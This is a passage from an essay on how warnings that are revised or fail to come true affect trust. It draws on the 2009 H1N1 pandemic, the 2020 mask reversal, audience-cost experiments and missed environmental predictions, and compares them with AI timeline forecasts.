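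Critics concluded that WHO had loosened its definition of a pandemic. Inside Story quotes two Canadian doctors, Richard Schabas and Neil Rau, who wrote that WHO had dropped the requirement for "widespread and severe disease" just before a virus appeared that met only the new definition. They blamed WHO's rigid attachment to its existing plans and rejected the theory of a drug-industry conspiracy.

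The early evidence was frightening. Of 899 hospital patients studied in Mexico that spring, 58 became critically ill, and 41% of those 58 died. But people sick enough to be in hospital reveal little about how dangerous an infection is for everyone else, and most people with this flu never needed to go. In August 2009 scientists advising the US president described a possible scenario of 30,000 to 90,000 American deaths. *Heading Off the Next Pandemic* gives later estimates of between 8,870 and 18,300, and a WHO figure of 18,500 deaths worldwide. (The worldwide figure must be far too low, since the upper estimate for the United States alone nearly matches it.)

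In the United States, 87% of those who died in the 2009 pandemic were under 65, and working-age adults were twelve times as likely to die of flu as in a typical season. The many people who called the pandemic a false alarm were therefore wrong. WHO was right that the virus would spread, but many experts, including some at WHO, overestimated how many people it would kill.

### The charge of exaggeration and WHO's defence

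In June 2010, members of national parliaments debated the swine flu response in the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation. Paul Flynn, the British politician who wrote the report behind the debate, called the outbreak "a pandemic that never really was" (PharmTech's *WHO May Have Overrated H1N1 Pandemic*). The Assembly passed a critical resolution by 60 votes to one (IP-Watch's *WHO Flu Misconduct Debate Polarising As Independent Review Advances*, 2010).

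The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe's resolution *Handling of the H1N1 pandemic* (2010) cites "overwhelming evidence" that WHO vastly overestimated the danger at the outset. Members complained of wasted money and unjustified fear, and were concerned that drug companies might have influenced major decisions. They also criticised WHO for being slow to revise its position. WHO didn't declare the pandemic over until 10 August 2010, fourteen months after it began. Critics were angry that WHO had not retreated, which is relevant when people who issue warnings worry that any retreat will look weak.

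Some countries had contracts to buy vaccine that took effect when WHO declared a pandemic, and critics accused WHO of rushing the declaration to enrich the manufacturers. WHO's own review committee addressed the accusation in *Strengthening Response to Pandemics and Other Public-Health Emergencies* (2011). Its chair, Harvey Fineberg, had co-written the review of the 1976 program. The committee found no evidence of malfeasance, or that commercial interests had influenced or tried to influence WHO's decisions. It also found that WHO had delayed the declaration until the evidence of sustained spread in several regions was undeniable.

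The committee answered the charge of exaggeration by arguing that critics should judge WHO by what it knew at the time. This is a fair defence for the spring of 2009, and the committee says that severity remained very uncertain through the middle of that year, but it is a weaker defence of what WHO said in 2010.

The committee harshly criticized WHO's communication. WHO had no consistent measure of severity, so it couldn't easily tell the public that the virus was spreading everywhere but was mild for most people. It held fewer press conferences after declaring the pandemic. It also kept the names of its emergency advisers secret to protect them from outside pressure, which made people think it had something to hide. Five members of that group and another adviser had declared possible conflicts of interest. WHO judged none of these serious enough to exclude anyone, but it didn't disclose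 them until the pandemic was over.

WHO had chosen the committee's members, and a WHO secretariat supported their work, so a determined critic could discount the verdict. But the committee had full access to internal documents and heard from prominent critics, including Flynn. It also criticised WHO in some detail, which makes its finding on commercial influence more believable.

### What happened to public trust

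In a Gallup poll published at the end of August 1976, 93% of Americans had heard of the program and 53% intended to get a shot. A little over a quarter of adults got one between October and mid-December. In other polls, the number of people intending to get a shot drifted down from mid-October, just after the Pittsburgh deaths. It was then too early in the flu season to conclude that the forecast had failed, so fear of the vaccine is the more likely cause of the decline.

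The weekly totals are harder to interpret. About 2.4 million people got shots in the week of the Pittsburgh scare, 6.4 million in the second week of November and 2.3 million in the second week of December. The December drop came before the suspension, while there was still no swine flu, but by then many of the keenest people had already had their shots, most private doctors weren't promoting the vaccine, and there was too little of the right kind for children. Local rates also varied widely. Pittsburgh vaccinated nearly 43% of its adults despite the deaths there, while Philadelphia vaccinated 23%.

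None of this shows whether people took the next warning less seriously. Neustadt and Fineberg thought the effect on the general public was probably small and possibly positive, since millions had heard of flu shots for the first time, but they admitted that nobody had good information. *Responding to Vaccine Safety Signals during Pandemic Influenza*, a much later modelling study, mentions lasting effects on people's willingness to seek vaccines and a loss of confidence in decision-makers as background to a simulation, but doesn't measure either.

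The effect on officials is easier to see. In January 1977, the CDC asked the states about restarting vaccinations. Almost all were willing to offer people at high risk the vaccine that also protected against the ordinary flu strain, but only a few would consider another public campaign. The new health secretary, Joseph Califano, replaced Sencer in February. When a different flu threatened later that year, the government proposed a much more modest program, although Neustadt and Fineberg suspect this was partly because of unresolved legal liability questions.

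Califano also showed that officials could recover some credibility fairly quickly. When ordinary flu broke out in a Miami nursing home in January, he had to decide whether to release the suspended vaccine for people at high risk. He brought in experts from beyond the usual advisers and opened their debate to the press and television cameras. Newspapers that had attacked the swine flu program praised the decision and how he made it.

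The evidence on trust is thinner for 2009. The Assembly predicted that confidence in public-health advice would drop, and that this could be disastrous in a worse pandemic. It cited no survey, and the review committee's summary contains no measure of public trust before or after. These documents show that many politicians and some doctors felt misled, but not whether ordinary people did or whether they behaved differently afterwards.

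Some of the distrust in 1976 had causes other than the forecast. CBS reporters decided in March that the program was probably political, after sources inside CDC told them it was unjustified. Ford was then fighting for his party's nomination. It would be months before anyone could know that the pandemic wouldn't come, so a more accurate forecast would not have prevented the reporters' suspicion, but having CDC announce the program instead of the president might have.

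In 2009 Schabas and Rau thought WHO had overreacted, but they didn't believe anyone had bought its decisions, so exaggeration alone was enough to lose some people's confidence. The suspicion about drug companies depended heavily on WHO's secrecy about its advisers, and it resembles the charge that AI warnings serve the companies building AI. WHO could have published the advisers' names, although it couldn't have known in June 2009 how mild the pandemic would be.

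## The 2020 reversal on face masks, and experiments on leaders who change position

Officials in 1976 and 2009 misjudged a danger and then had to defend themselves, so those cases can't show how much changing a message harms a reputation by itself. In spring 2020 American health officials reversed their advice on face masks in less than a month, and researchers soon began testing how people react to such changes. Political scientists had already run similar experiments about presidents who threaten war and then back down. In both sets of experiments, people generally think less of a source that changes position, but an explanation can undo most or all of the damage.

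### The advice and its reversal

On 8 March 2020 Anthony Fauci, who directed the government's infectious-disease institute, told the CBS program *60 Minutes* that "there's no reason to be walking around with a mask." Snopes' *Did Anthony Fauci Say People No Longer Need to Wear Masks?* notes that the Surgeon General, WHO and the CDC all took the same view at the time. According to CBS News' *March 2020* (2020), WHO and the CDC told healthy people to wear masks only when caring for someone who had or might have the virus.

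The sentence that most people remember leaves out Fauci's reasons and his qualification. He said that masks protected the wearer less than people thought, that wearers kept touching their faces, and that health workers and sick people needed the masks more. He was open about the risk of a shortage at the time. In the transcript in *Outdated Fauci Video on Face Masks Shared Out of Context* (2020), the interviewer asks whether mask-wearing could lead to a shortage, and Fauci replies, "Exactly, that's the point." He also said that he had nothing against people who wanted to wear a mask.

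On 3 April the CDC began recommending cloth face coverings in places where people couldn't easily keep their distance, such as grocery stores. It cited recent studies showing that many infected people had no symptoms, and that others could spread the virus before their symptoms appeared. Fauci had already said in March that masks were important for keeping infected people from infecting others. That reasoning supports masks for everyone if nobody can tell who is infected. Cloth masks also didn't use up supplies that hospitals needed. When President Trump announced the change, he stressed that the CDC was not recommending surgical masks, and he called the advice "voluntary," according to PolitiFact.

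In the mask reversal, officials moved from reassurance to greater urgency. They had told healthy people not to bother with masks and then recommended them to the general public, though they had never called the virus harmless.

The new evidence justifies the change better than it justifies the original wording. Fauci's phrase "no reason" was far more definite than the qualified case he went on to make. PolitiFact reports that when an interviewer later reminded him how definitive he had been, he said he "would have analyzed it a little bit better" if he could do it again. On another program he defended himself with the old saying about changing one's mind when the facts change. A critic writing for the Cato Institute blamed the original advice on bad economics rather than uncertain science.

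### The accusation of lying

In May 2020, when Fauci was already recommending face coverings, Facebook pages shared a clip of his March interview without its date, which made it look as if he still opposed masks. Fauci was quoted accurately but his statement was out of date, whereas the AI 2027 team's forecasts were misreported as more certain than they were. In both cases, many people never learned what the source currently thought.

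In December 2020 Senator Marco Rubio wrote on Twitter that Fauci had "lied about masks in March." *Marco Rubio says Anthony Fauci lied about masks. Fauci didn't* (Greenberg, 2020) rated this false, because Fauci had mentioned the shortage and the advice changed after researchers found that people without symptoms were spreading the virus. Better evidence of his honesty came in June 2021, when news organisations obtained 866 pages of his emails. Critics seized on an early message advising against a mask, but according to Logically Facts it matched what he was telling the public at the time. That match is evidence that he did not privately believe in masks while publicly discouraging them.

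None of this settled the matter. Fauci was still facing criticism for the remark in February 2021, when *SciCheck Video* (2021) went over the history again. A reversal is especially costly when opponents can present it as proof of a lie, and the mixture of reasons in March made that easy. An official who says that masks don't help much and also that hospitals badly need them sounds inconsistent even if both statements are true. (Trained staff may get more out of a mask, and they meet far more infected people.)

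Many people did follow the new advice. *Mask-Wearing Increased After a Government Recommendation* treated the change as a natural experiment and, using survey answers about 27 kinds of behaviour, found that mask-wearing rose. So officials could still persuade people after their earlier advice. But the study can't show how many more people would have worn masks if officials had recommended them from the start, or had said in March that they weren't sure.

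### Reminding people that advice has changed

*A brief forewarning intervention overcomes negative effects of salient changes* (Gretton, Meyers and colleagues, 2021) measured the harm done by the change itself by describing the same history in two ways. In October 2020, 300 people in Canada and the United States read four short passages about COVID-19. The passage on masks said either that officials had advised against them "months ago" and now recommended them, or that officials had recommended them months ago and still did. Both versions were defensible, because "months ago" could refer to a time before or after the reversal. The other three passages covered social distancing, infection by children, and spread by people without symptoms.

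People who read about changes rated public health authorities 0.47 points lower for expertise on a seven-point scale. They also rated them 0.31 points lower for trustworthiness, though that difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Their ratings of scientists were lower by about as much on both measures. Among Canadians, reading about changes also reduced the intention to download a contact-tracing app from 3.16 to 2.41 out of 5. It made no difference to Americans' intention to download an app, or to either group's intention to get vaccinated.

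Gretton and colleagues then tried to prevent the loss. They recruited 1,399 Americans and showed half of them a 98-word message before the passages. It explained that science improves as better evidence arrives, and asked readers to imagine being a health official who wanted to follow the best evidence and therefore had to keep changing the advice. These are the average ratings of public health authorities, along with people's intention to get vaccinated:

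| | No message, advice unchanged | No message, advice changed | Message, advice unchanged | Message, advice changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expertise (1 to 7) | 5.30 | 4.91 | 5.01 | 5.09 |
| Trustworthiness (1 to 7) | 5.17 | 4.80 | 4.98 | 5.08 |
| Intention to get vaccinated (1 to 5) | 3.81 | 3.62 | 3.79 | 3.87 |

Without the message, reading about changes lowered ratings by nearly 0.4 points, or roughly a quarter of the typical spread among individuals. With the message, the changes did not measurably lower ratings. But when the advice had stayed the same, the message lowered the authorities' expertise rating, perhaps because it raised doubts that readers wouldn't otherwise have had. Forecasters who constantly say their forecast may change could therefore seem slightly less expert if it stays the same.

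This is more encouraging than Breznitz's finding that explaining a cancelled threat did not restore its credibility. Breznitz explained after the cancellation, whereas this message came before the reminder of the changes. Timing may not fully explain the difference, since participants in late 2020 already knew that the mask advice had changed months earlier, and the message still helped.

In the study by Gretton and colleagues, the researchers explained why advice changes. They acknowledge that an official who gave the same explanation while changing the advice might seem to be making excuses, and they suggest having someone else give it. For AI forecasts, an independent body could explain why estimates move, so that the forecasters don't have to defend themselves.

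All the changes in these passages were towards more caution. Gretton and colleagues think people might be more forgiving when advice becomes less strict, because the source seems to have erred on the safe side, but they didn't test this. The closest thing to a test is *Shifting medical guidelines*, an experiment with 1,263 people in the UK. Participants read either the familiar advice to finish a course of antibiotics or a new message telling them to stop once they felt better. The new message changed both what people believed and what they thought experts believed. People can evidently accept a reversal that makes advice less strict, at least when the new advice is easy to follow.

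### Revised projections and admissions of uncertainty

Health officials also had to revise their projections of how many people would die. *Model uncertainty, political contestation, and public trust in science* (Kreps and Kriner, 2020) reports five survey experiments, with more than 6,000 Americans, on how people respond when politicians and scientists play up or play down the uncertainty in such projections.

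Kreps and Kriner found that playing down uncertainty raised support in the short term. Stories that emphasized the most alarming projections increased support for using models to guide policy by 21%. But when projections were later reversed, the gain could shrink, and in some cases trust in science fell. The results were broadly similar for the invented source that announced a 90% chance of danger.

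Kreps and Kriner found that emphasising uncertainty could also reduce trust in some contexts, whereas stating a probability helped in the road-salting experiments. But the students in those experiments had to decide whether to pay for salt. A member of the public who hears that an epidemic model might be badly wrong has no such decision to make, and may conclude that the scientists don't know what they are doing. According to PsyPost, Kreps advises describing a model as a simplified picture and a best estimate.

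The reaction also depends on what people already think. Dries, McDowell and colleagues (2025) predicted that admitting uncertainty would reduce trust more among people whose existing beliefs fitted the evidence (*The effect of uncertainty communication on public trust depends on belief–evidence consistency*). If so, careful hedging about AI would disappoint people who are already alarmed, and they are often the ones giving money and time.

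In early April 2020, Rafkin and colleagues tested how a leader's inconsistency affects people's response to someone else's forecast. They showed about 1,900 Americans the latest CDC projection of deaths. Some had first read statements in which Trump played down the virus, followed by others in which he acknowledged the danger. This group trusted the government less and moved their own estimates less towards the projection than people who hadn't read his earlier statements. Trump's inconsistency appears to have damaged a reputation he shared with the CDC. But Gretton and colleagues note that participants may have objected to his original complacency rather than to his change of position.

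### Audience costs

Political scientists have studied reversals for longer, because reversals affect whether a country's threats are believable. In 1994 James Fearon argued that a leader who publicly threatens another country and then backs down suffers politically at home, and may become less popular or even be removed from office. Fearon called these consequences audience costs. He argued that they make threats more credible, because the other country knows that the leader would suffer for bluffing.

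The reputational damage from backing down is hard to observe in real politics. Leaders who expect severe damage avoid making the threat, so historians can mostly study only cases where the damage was small. Tomz (2007), in *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations*, avoided this problem by presenting members of the public with a hypothetical crisis in which one country invades another and the US president responds. Approval was 16 percentage points lower for a president who threatened to intervene and then didn't than for one who stayed out all along. The gap was larger when the president had escalated further before backing down. Most respondents said they disapproved because the president had said one thing and done another.

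The finding has held up well, though the effect may be smaller than it first appeared. In early 2023, researchers repeated the experiment in seven democracies, including Brazil, India and Japan, with about 3,000 people in each. Backing down reduced support for the leader in every country, but the average effect was about half as large as in the original experiment.

These experiments separate changing position from being wrong more clearly than the mask case does. In the version that compares different kinds of reversal, participants never learn whether staying out led to disaster or going in succeeded, so they judge the president only on what the president said and did and any reason given.

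### Backing out and backing in

If people simply dislike inconsistency, they should also punish a president who promises to stay out of a war and then joins it. In *Backing Out or Backing In?*, Levy, McKoy and colleagues tested this in 2014 with 2,226 Americans recruited online. They called breaking a threat "backing out," which resembles a forecaster's retreat, and breaking a promise of restraint "backing in," which resembles an escalation.

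Some participants also learned why the president had changed course. They read that new information had shown whether joining the conflict was in America's interest, and that military experts agreed with the new decision. The comparisons below are with a consistent president who ended up doing the same thing:

| President's statement | President's action | Reason given for change | Approval | Compared with a consistent president |
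|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will stay out | Stays out | | 51% | |
| Will send troops | Stays out | None | 29% | −22 points |
| Will send troops | Stays out | New information | 65% | +14 points |
| Will send troops | Sends troops | | 53% | |
| Will stay out | Sends troops | None | 41% | −12 points |
| Will stay out | Sends troops | New information | 51% | −2 points |

When the president gave no reason, backing out lowered approval nearly twice as much as backing in. When the president gave a reason, backing out led to higher approval than never having made a threat, and backing in caused no loss of approval that the survey could reliably detect.

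The penalty for backing in may not be real. *Backing Out but Backing In Audience Costs?* (2022) repeated the experiment in the summer of 2021 and again found that backing out reduced support for the president, but backing in did not. Overall, people seem to forgive escalations more readily than retreats. That fits the warm reception Hinton and Bengio got when they raised the alarm, and the laboratory finding that people who had experienced missed alarms took later warnings more seriously.

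Levy and colleagues offer two explanations. First, participants who were given no reason for the change were 8 points more likely to assume that the president had received new information if he had backed in than if he had backed out, so they seem to have supplied the excuse themselves. Second, a promise to stay out may sound temporary, while the threat in the experiment stated exactly what would trigger it, a continued attack. Reversals are easier to notice when the original commitment was precise, so a source that retracts an AI warning with a specific date is more exposed than one that retracts a vague assurance that there is nothing to worry about yet.

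Levy and colleagues also asked whether other countries would believe the president's threats and promises in future. The share who thought this unlikely was more than 30 points higher after either kind of reversal than for a consistent president. Backing out made people over 30 points more likely to call the president incompetent, while backing in made them only 8 points more likely to do so. The public may therefore like a leader who backs in and still expect others to doubt that leader's next promise. The researchers treat these follow-up answers as a first attempt, since people may have understood the questions differently. But belief matters more than approval for persuasive power, and backing in also appears to damage belief.

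Revising a forecast should also be easier to forgive than backing down from a threat. The president in these experiments decides whether to send troops, but forecasters don't decide when AGI arrives, and they may revise a forecast only to match the evidence. Calls for action are closer to what the experiments tested. A campaign group that demands an immediate halt to AI development and then drops the demand has changed what it wants people to do, and supporters can reasonably ask why.

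### How much a reason helps

Levendusky and Horowitz had found earlier, in 2012, that citing new information could restore approval for a president who backed down. In their experiment, 39% approved of such a president, against 33% for one who never got involved. That 6-point difference was too small to rule out chance, so the safest reading of the two studies is that a good reason removes the penalty for backing down. It is less certain that a good reason makes a president more popular than one who never got involved.

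Levy and colleagues had given participants two reasons at once, so they ran a follow-up survey that separated them. New intelligence and the agreement of military experts each reduced the penalty, and intelligence seemed to help slightly more. This suggests that someone revising an AI timeline may do at least as well by citing the data that changed the forecast as by noting that other experts have changed theirs.

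In both the health and war experiments, people judged a reversal less harshly when they understood it as a response to evidence. Gretton and colleagues explained in general why health advice changes, while the president in the war experiments gave a reason for one decision. Nobody seems to have compared the two approaches directly, but a forecaster could use both.

Explanations probably work less well in practice than they did in either set of experiments. Participants had no grounds to doubt the reasons they were given, and no opponents were telling them the reasons were false. The CDC cited new studies on the day it changed its mask advice, which is very close to the approach these experiments support, but a senator was still accusing Fauci of lying almost nine months later.

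### Where party loyalty matters more

Trump had said he wouldn't wear a mask, but on 1 July 2020 he told a television interviewer that he thought masks were a good idea and that he had worn one. Konechni (2026) used this unexpected change to study how supporters respond when their leader reverses position. The data came from a panel of 5,169 Americans who reported their behaviour about every two weeks.

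In the days after the interview, Republicans became five percentage points more likely to wear a mask, while Democrats' behaviour didn't change. Petrova (2026) reports in *Trump's 2020 pivot on face masks changed Republican behavior* that this closed about 40% of the gap between the parties. The effect was strongest among Republicans in states where infections were rising fastest. Yet Republicans were no more likely than before to think masks worked.

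Trump's supporters therefore followed a reversal that came with almost no argument, changing their behaviour but not their beliefs. They were reporting their own behaviour, so some may have exaggerated to show loyalty. Trump's remark about the Lone Ranger closed a good part of the large gap between the parties that remained after months of scientific explanation. Another analysis found that party allegiance predicted local mask use better than the severity of the local outbreak or local policy did.

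Criticism can also do more damage when it comes from an expected ally. Kreps and Kriner found that criticism of COVID-19 models lowered trust in science more when it came from Democratic politicians than when it came from Republicans. People expected Democrats to side with the scientists, so they learned more from a Democrat's doubts. The same may be true of AI warnings, which could be another reason Kokotajlo's retreat made headlines.

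People with firm opinions may not care much about consistency. In an experiment on trade policy, respondents who already supported or opposed free trade reacted only weakly when they learned that their leader had broken a trade agreement, while those with no opinion disapproved more strongly. If AI is similar, a reversal will do little to the speaker's reputation among people who are already convinced or hostile. It will do the most damage among the undecided, who are the people it is most important to warn.

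## Environmental predictions with dates that passed

The best-known predictions of environmental collapse came mainly from researchers and campaigners, as warnings about AI do, whereas governments issued most of the warnings and promises in the mask and war studies. Critics now cite these environmental predictions against AI warnings. Some of the predictions are more than fifty years old, so their outcomes are known, and so is what became of the people who made them.

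### Paul Ehrlich's famines

In 1967 Paul Ehrlich, a Stanford biologist who specialised in butterflies, wrote that "sometime between 1970 and 1985, the world will undergo vast famines," according to the Washington Examiner's *Paul Ehrlich 1932-2026*. His bestseller *The Population Bomb* followed in May 1968. As Smithsonian magazine's *The Book That Incited a Worldwide Fear of Overpopulation* recounts, it promised that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s, and that nothing could prevent a substantial rise in the world's death rate. Ehrlich later told CBS News that "sometime in the next 15 years, the end will come." (Smithsonian dates this remark to 1970, and the documentary makers Retro Report date it to 1979. The deadline has passed either way.)

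Starvation killed four to five million people in the 1970s, mostly because of war. That is at most a fortieth of 200 million, the smallest number that "hundreds of millions" could mean. The global death rate did not jump. Since 1968 the world's population has more than doubled, while the share of people who are hungry has fallen from about one in four to one in ten.

Ehrlich complained that critics kept quoting his "scenarios" as predictions. The book did say the scenarios were only possibilities, and *AI 2027* could say something similar about its story. But Ehrlich also made flat predictions, sometimes in the book and more often outside it, so his audience didn't invent the certainty. He told Retro Report that he had "expressed more certainty" because he was trying to get people to act.

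Paul Ehrlich argued that ecologists think about timing very differently from other people. Stewart Brand, a former student of his who had once organised a public fast to protest against overpopulation, asked in response how many years the world has to go without ending before you decide that your reason for expecting the end was wrong. Because Brand had been a committed supporter, his loss of faith is better evidence of lost credibility than criticism from people who had always disagreed.

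Ehrlich never retreated from his warnings, and in 2009 he said that *The Population Bomb* had been "way too optimistic" (Kovarik, *Remembering Paul Ehrlich*, 2026). In some circles, his refusal to revise a failed warning did very little harm to his reputation. He won two major scientific awards in 1990 and appeared on *60 Minutes* as late as 2023, though some critics called him a "Chicken Little" alarmist (*Biologist Who Warned About Population Growth*, Stanford Magazine, 2026).

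The critics' favourite example was a bet that Ehrlich lost. In 1980 the economist Julian Simon wagered that the prices of five metals would fall over the next decade, and Ehrlich, who expected scarcity, bet that they would rise. The prices fell, and Ehrlich sent Simon a check for $576.07. He was somewhat unlucky, because the same prices rose in the decades before and after, but he had agreed to a public test with a fixed date.

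### When people act on a warning

A warning that people heed can later look like a false alarm, which disaster planners call the "preparedness paradox." The philosopher Hans Jonas, quoted in the Claremont Review of Books, wrote that "the prophecy of doom is made to avert its coming." He thought it would be very unjust to mock the alarmists later because things hadn't turned out so badly.

When the date of a predicted disaster passes without one, the effect on trust depends on whether the audience thinks people acted on the warning. Suppose an audience gives a source a 60% chance of being reliable, and the source says that a disaster is 80% likely if people do nothing and 10% likely if they act. If the source is alarmist, the real chance is 5% in both cases. Under Bayes' rule, when no disaster occurs, an audience that believes nobody acted lowers its trust to 24%, while one that believes people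 did act lowers it only to 59%. In this example, the source gains no trust even if its warning prevented the disaster.

Anyone whose predicted disaster doesn't happen can claim that the warning prevented it, so the claim needs evidence that people acted on the warning and that their actions were enough. That claim doesn't hold up for the famines Ehrlich predicted. He proposed reducing births, but in 1969 he wrote that most of the people who would die in the coming cataclysm had already been born. Lower birth rates could hardly have saved them within a few years.

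Kovarik gives most of the credit for preventing famine to the Green Revolution, a campaign to spread high-yield wheat and rice, pesticides and farm machinery. One of its leaders, Norman Borlaug, won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1970, two years after Ehrlich's book came out, so the work must already have been well advanced. Our World in Data's *Famines* (2013) also attributes the long fall in famine deaths to trade, better health care, the spread of democracy and a decline in war.

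The wider alarm about food is harder to dismiss. Other scientists had been warning about population since the 1940s, and Borlaug agreed with Ehrlich in his Nobel lecture that better crops had brought only temporary relief. Fear of famine may well have helped secure funding for the research that prevented it, even if Ehrlich's version of the warning came too late to make a difference.

Governments did act on the fear of overpopulation, often brutally. India had begun to adopt population control before the book appeared, and in the mid-1970s it sterilised more than eight million people, many of them by force. Dorling says in *Paul R. Ehrlich obituary* that the Ehrlichs' work encouraged this program and China's one-child policy, though he also credits it with helping to make contraception more widely available. Ehrlich supported sterilisation and thought compulsion might be necessary, but he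 didn't accept responsibility for the abuses.

### How 2030 to 2052 became "twelve years"

In October 2018 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, concluded that the world was likely to reach 1.5°C of warming between 2030 and 2052, or 12 to 34 years later, if it kept warming at the current rate. This range became the most famous climate deadline, reduced to a single number in a Guardian headline: "we have 12 years to limit climate change catastrophe."

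*Why setting a climate deadline is dangerous* (Asayama, Bellamy and colleagues, 2019) traces the slogan further back, to a 1992 treaty that committed governments to preventing "dangerous" interference with the climate. Negotiators later expressed the danger as a temperature limit, scientists converted the limit into a budget of carbon dioxide, and others divided the budget by current emissions to get the time remaining. Each step was reasonable, but by the end a judgement about how much risk to accept looked like a date on which something would happen.

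Myles Allen, a lead author of the IPCC report, explained the 12-year figure in *Why protesters should be wary of '12 years to climate breakdown' rhetoric* (2019). The best estimate was that the world had warmed by 1°C and was warming by slightly more than 0.2°C a decade, which would bring it to 1.5°C around 2040. If warming had reached 1.2°C and was running at 0.25°C a decade, both within the range of uncertainty, the remaining 0.3°C would take 12 years. The slogan included only this early end of the range.

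The IPCC also did not say that catastrophe begins at 1.5°C. Allen expected that another quarter of a degree would not feel like Armageddon to most of the teenagers then striking from school, and asked what they would think in 2030. He rejected the claim that the world had 12 years to act. In the IPCC's scenarios with a good chance of staying below 1.5°C, emissions fell by about half by 2030, so cuts had to begin immediately. Missing that target would not mean that all was lost.

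Campaigners and politicians mostly ignored these distinctions. Future Earth's *What Is To Be Done about Doomsday?* (2019) lists Extinction Rebellion and Greta Thunberg among those who used the slogan, and quotes the congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez saying that the world would end in 12 years "if we don't address climate change." *The climate emergency* (Hayes, 2021) cites a headline that shortened the deadline, "12 years to save the planet? Make that 18 months."

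Allen, who supported the school strikes, said scientists hesitate to correct slogans because people who want to dismiss the whole issue seize on whatever they say. Asayama and colleagues thought staying quiet was worse. They feared cynical, cry-wolf reactions when the expected disaster didn't arrive, and wanted the IPCC to challenge the deadline openly. They wrote that the IPCC and most climate scientists appeared to endorse the deadline by saying nothing about it. They also worried that governments would look for ways to extend it, such as reflecting sunlight to hold temperatures down while emissions continued.

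The slogan therefore misreports a warning, and it can't be counted as a failed prediction before 2030. If that year is hot and unpleasant but otherwise normal, many people will probably blame climate scientists for a prediction that wasn't in their report.

### Seventy-nine predictions of catastrophe

David Rode and Paul Fischbeck of Carnegie Mellon University collected 79 predictions of climate catastrophe made since the first Earth Day in 1970. By the end of 2020, the dates of 48 of them had passed uneventfully, according to a university press release, *The risks of communicating extreme climate forecasts* (2021). About 43% of the 79 did not mention uncertainty about the date.

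According to the release, the apocalypse is "always about 20 years out," because predictions gave an average of 22 years before 2000 and 21 years after. But the later average is misleading, because a few distant dates must have raised it. Only 11 of the predictions came before 2000, so at least 37 of the 48 that expired were among the 68 later ones. A prediction made after 2000 that expired by 2020 can't have given the world more than about 20 years. More than half of the later predictions therefore gave less time than the average, some probably much less.

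Rode and Fischbeck (2021), in *Apocalypse now?*, found that scientists mentioned uncertainty in 81% of their forecasts, while other people did so in less than half of theirs. Forecasts that mentioned uncertainty also had a smaller presence online. They suggest that the media may be "anti-uncertainty" rather than "anti-science," and that the least qualified people therefore get the most attention. AI forecasters have a similar problem, since people repeated the year 2027 much more widely than the probabilities behind it.

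Rode and Fischbeck argue that a string of failed predictions undermines trust in the underlying science, even when it is sound. A forecaster may correctly predict that the sea will rise but wrongly predict that it will drown a city, because people build defences or move. The public then doubts the sea-level forecast too. Rode and Fischbeck also suspect that scientists who try to present a united front make the danger sound more serious but make themselves less credible.

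This is plausible, but the 48 failures don't show that anyone lost trust. They are also weak evidence about ordinary climate forecasts, because Rode and Fischbeck collected only predictions of catastrophe. Some of the failures are debatable too. Prince Charles repeatedly warned of "irretrievable ecosystem collapse" unless people acted by a certain date, and set a new date when the old one passed. Strictly, a missed deadline for action means it is too late to prevent the collapse, so it doesn't show that the danger was imaginary. But by setting a new deadline, he implied that the first one hadn't been real.

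### Whether the public stopped believing

An experiment on climate deadlines found no harm from using them. Patrice Kohl and Neil Stenhouse recruited more than 1,000 participants and gave some a news article with a deadline for climate action and others an article that mentioned the deadline and then refuted it. A control group read nothing. The University of Central Florida's *Deadlines May Be Effective in Building Support for Climate Change Action* reports that, compared with the control group, people who read the deadline article saw climate change as a greater threat and were more likely to want the government to make it a priority. Both they and the people who read the refutation also felt more able to do something about climate change.

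This result counts against the fear that deadlines make people give up. The experiment didn't test the cry-wolf effect, because no participant saw a deadline pass. The control group read no article, so part of the effect may come from reading anything about climate change.

Polls cover a longer period. In March 2026, 44% of Americans worried "a great deal" about global warming, close to the record of 46% in 2020, according to Gallup's *Climate Change Concern Near Its High Point in U.S*. In 2011 the figure had been 25%. But the parties have moved in opposite directions:

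| | Worry a great deal, 2009–2016 average | Worry a great deal, average since 2017 | Blame human activity, 2001 | Blame human activity, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 49% | 69% | 72% | 90% |
| Independents | 29% | 45% | 59% | 65% |
| Republicans | 15% | 11% | 52% | 28% |

Only 6% of Republicans worried a great deal in 2026, the lowest figure Gallup has recorded for them. In *Americans Are Increasingly Pessimistic About Avoiding the Worst Effects of Climate Change*, a Pew Research Center report, Kennedy and Pula (2026) found more stability over the past decade, using a question that let people say they weren't sure. The share of Republicans who blame human activity was 20% in 2016 and 21% in 2026, while the share of Democrats who do rose from 66% to 75%.

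Missed dates probably don't explain the partisan split, because Democrats saw the same predictions fail and became more worried. The failures may have given already doubtful Republicans a good argument, much as GPT-5 did for Sacks and Krishnan, but people seem to have mainly followed their party.

Gallup's question about whether the news exaggerates the seriousness of global warming is the closest of these to a measure of trust in climate scientists, though it doesn't measure that trust directly. In 2026, 71% of Republicans and 3% of Democrats said the news does exaggerate it. The overall figure was 32%, the lowest since 2006, so the public as a whole has not become more suspicious of climate warnings.

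Warm weather may be masking some of the damage from these predictions, as rapid AI progress may have done in 2026. People who feel the warming have a reason to worry that doesn't depend on forecasts. In each of the three years when most Americans reported an unusually warm winter, the share who worried a great deal about global warming was at least five percentage points higher than the year before.

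### Bill Gates changes his emphasis

On 28 October 2025 Bill Gates, who has spent heavily on clean energy, published *Three tough truths about climate*, a memo intended to influence the coming UN climate conference in Brazil. In it he rejected a "doomsday view" of climate change. According to ThePrint, he wrote that this view was making much of the climate community "focus too much on near-term emissions goals." He still called the problem serious and wanted to reach zero emissions, but not by cutting money for health and development in poor countries.

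ThePrint reported this as Gates abandoning his own "long-standing" doomsday view, but the memo attributes that view to other people. He had sounded more alarmed before. Deccan Herald (2025) notes that in 2021 he spoke of corals dying and never coming back, and that the memo didn't address such irreversible changes. So Gates did retreat, but less than some readers would have thought.

Gates expected criticism, including accusations of hypocrisy over his own carbon footprint. Worland (2025) wrote in Time that the memo "ignited a firestorm." Not all experts were hostile. Mike Hulme, one of the researchers who had called climate deadlines dangerous in 2019, saw in it the argument he had been making since 2008, that climate change is a real but not existential risk (*Three Tough Truths About Climate*, 2025).

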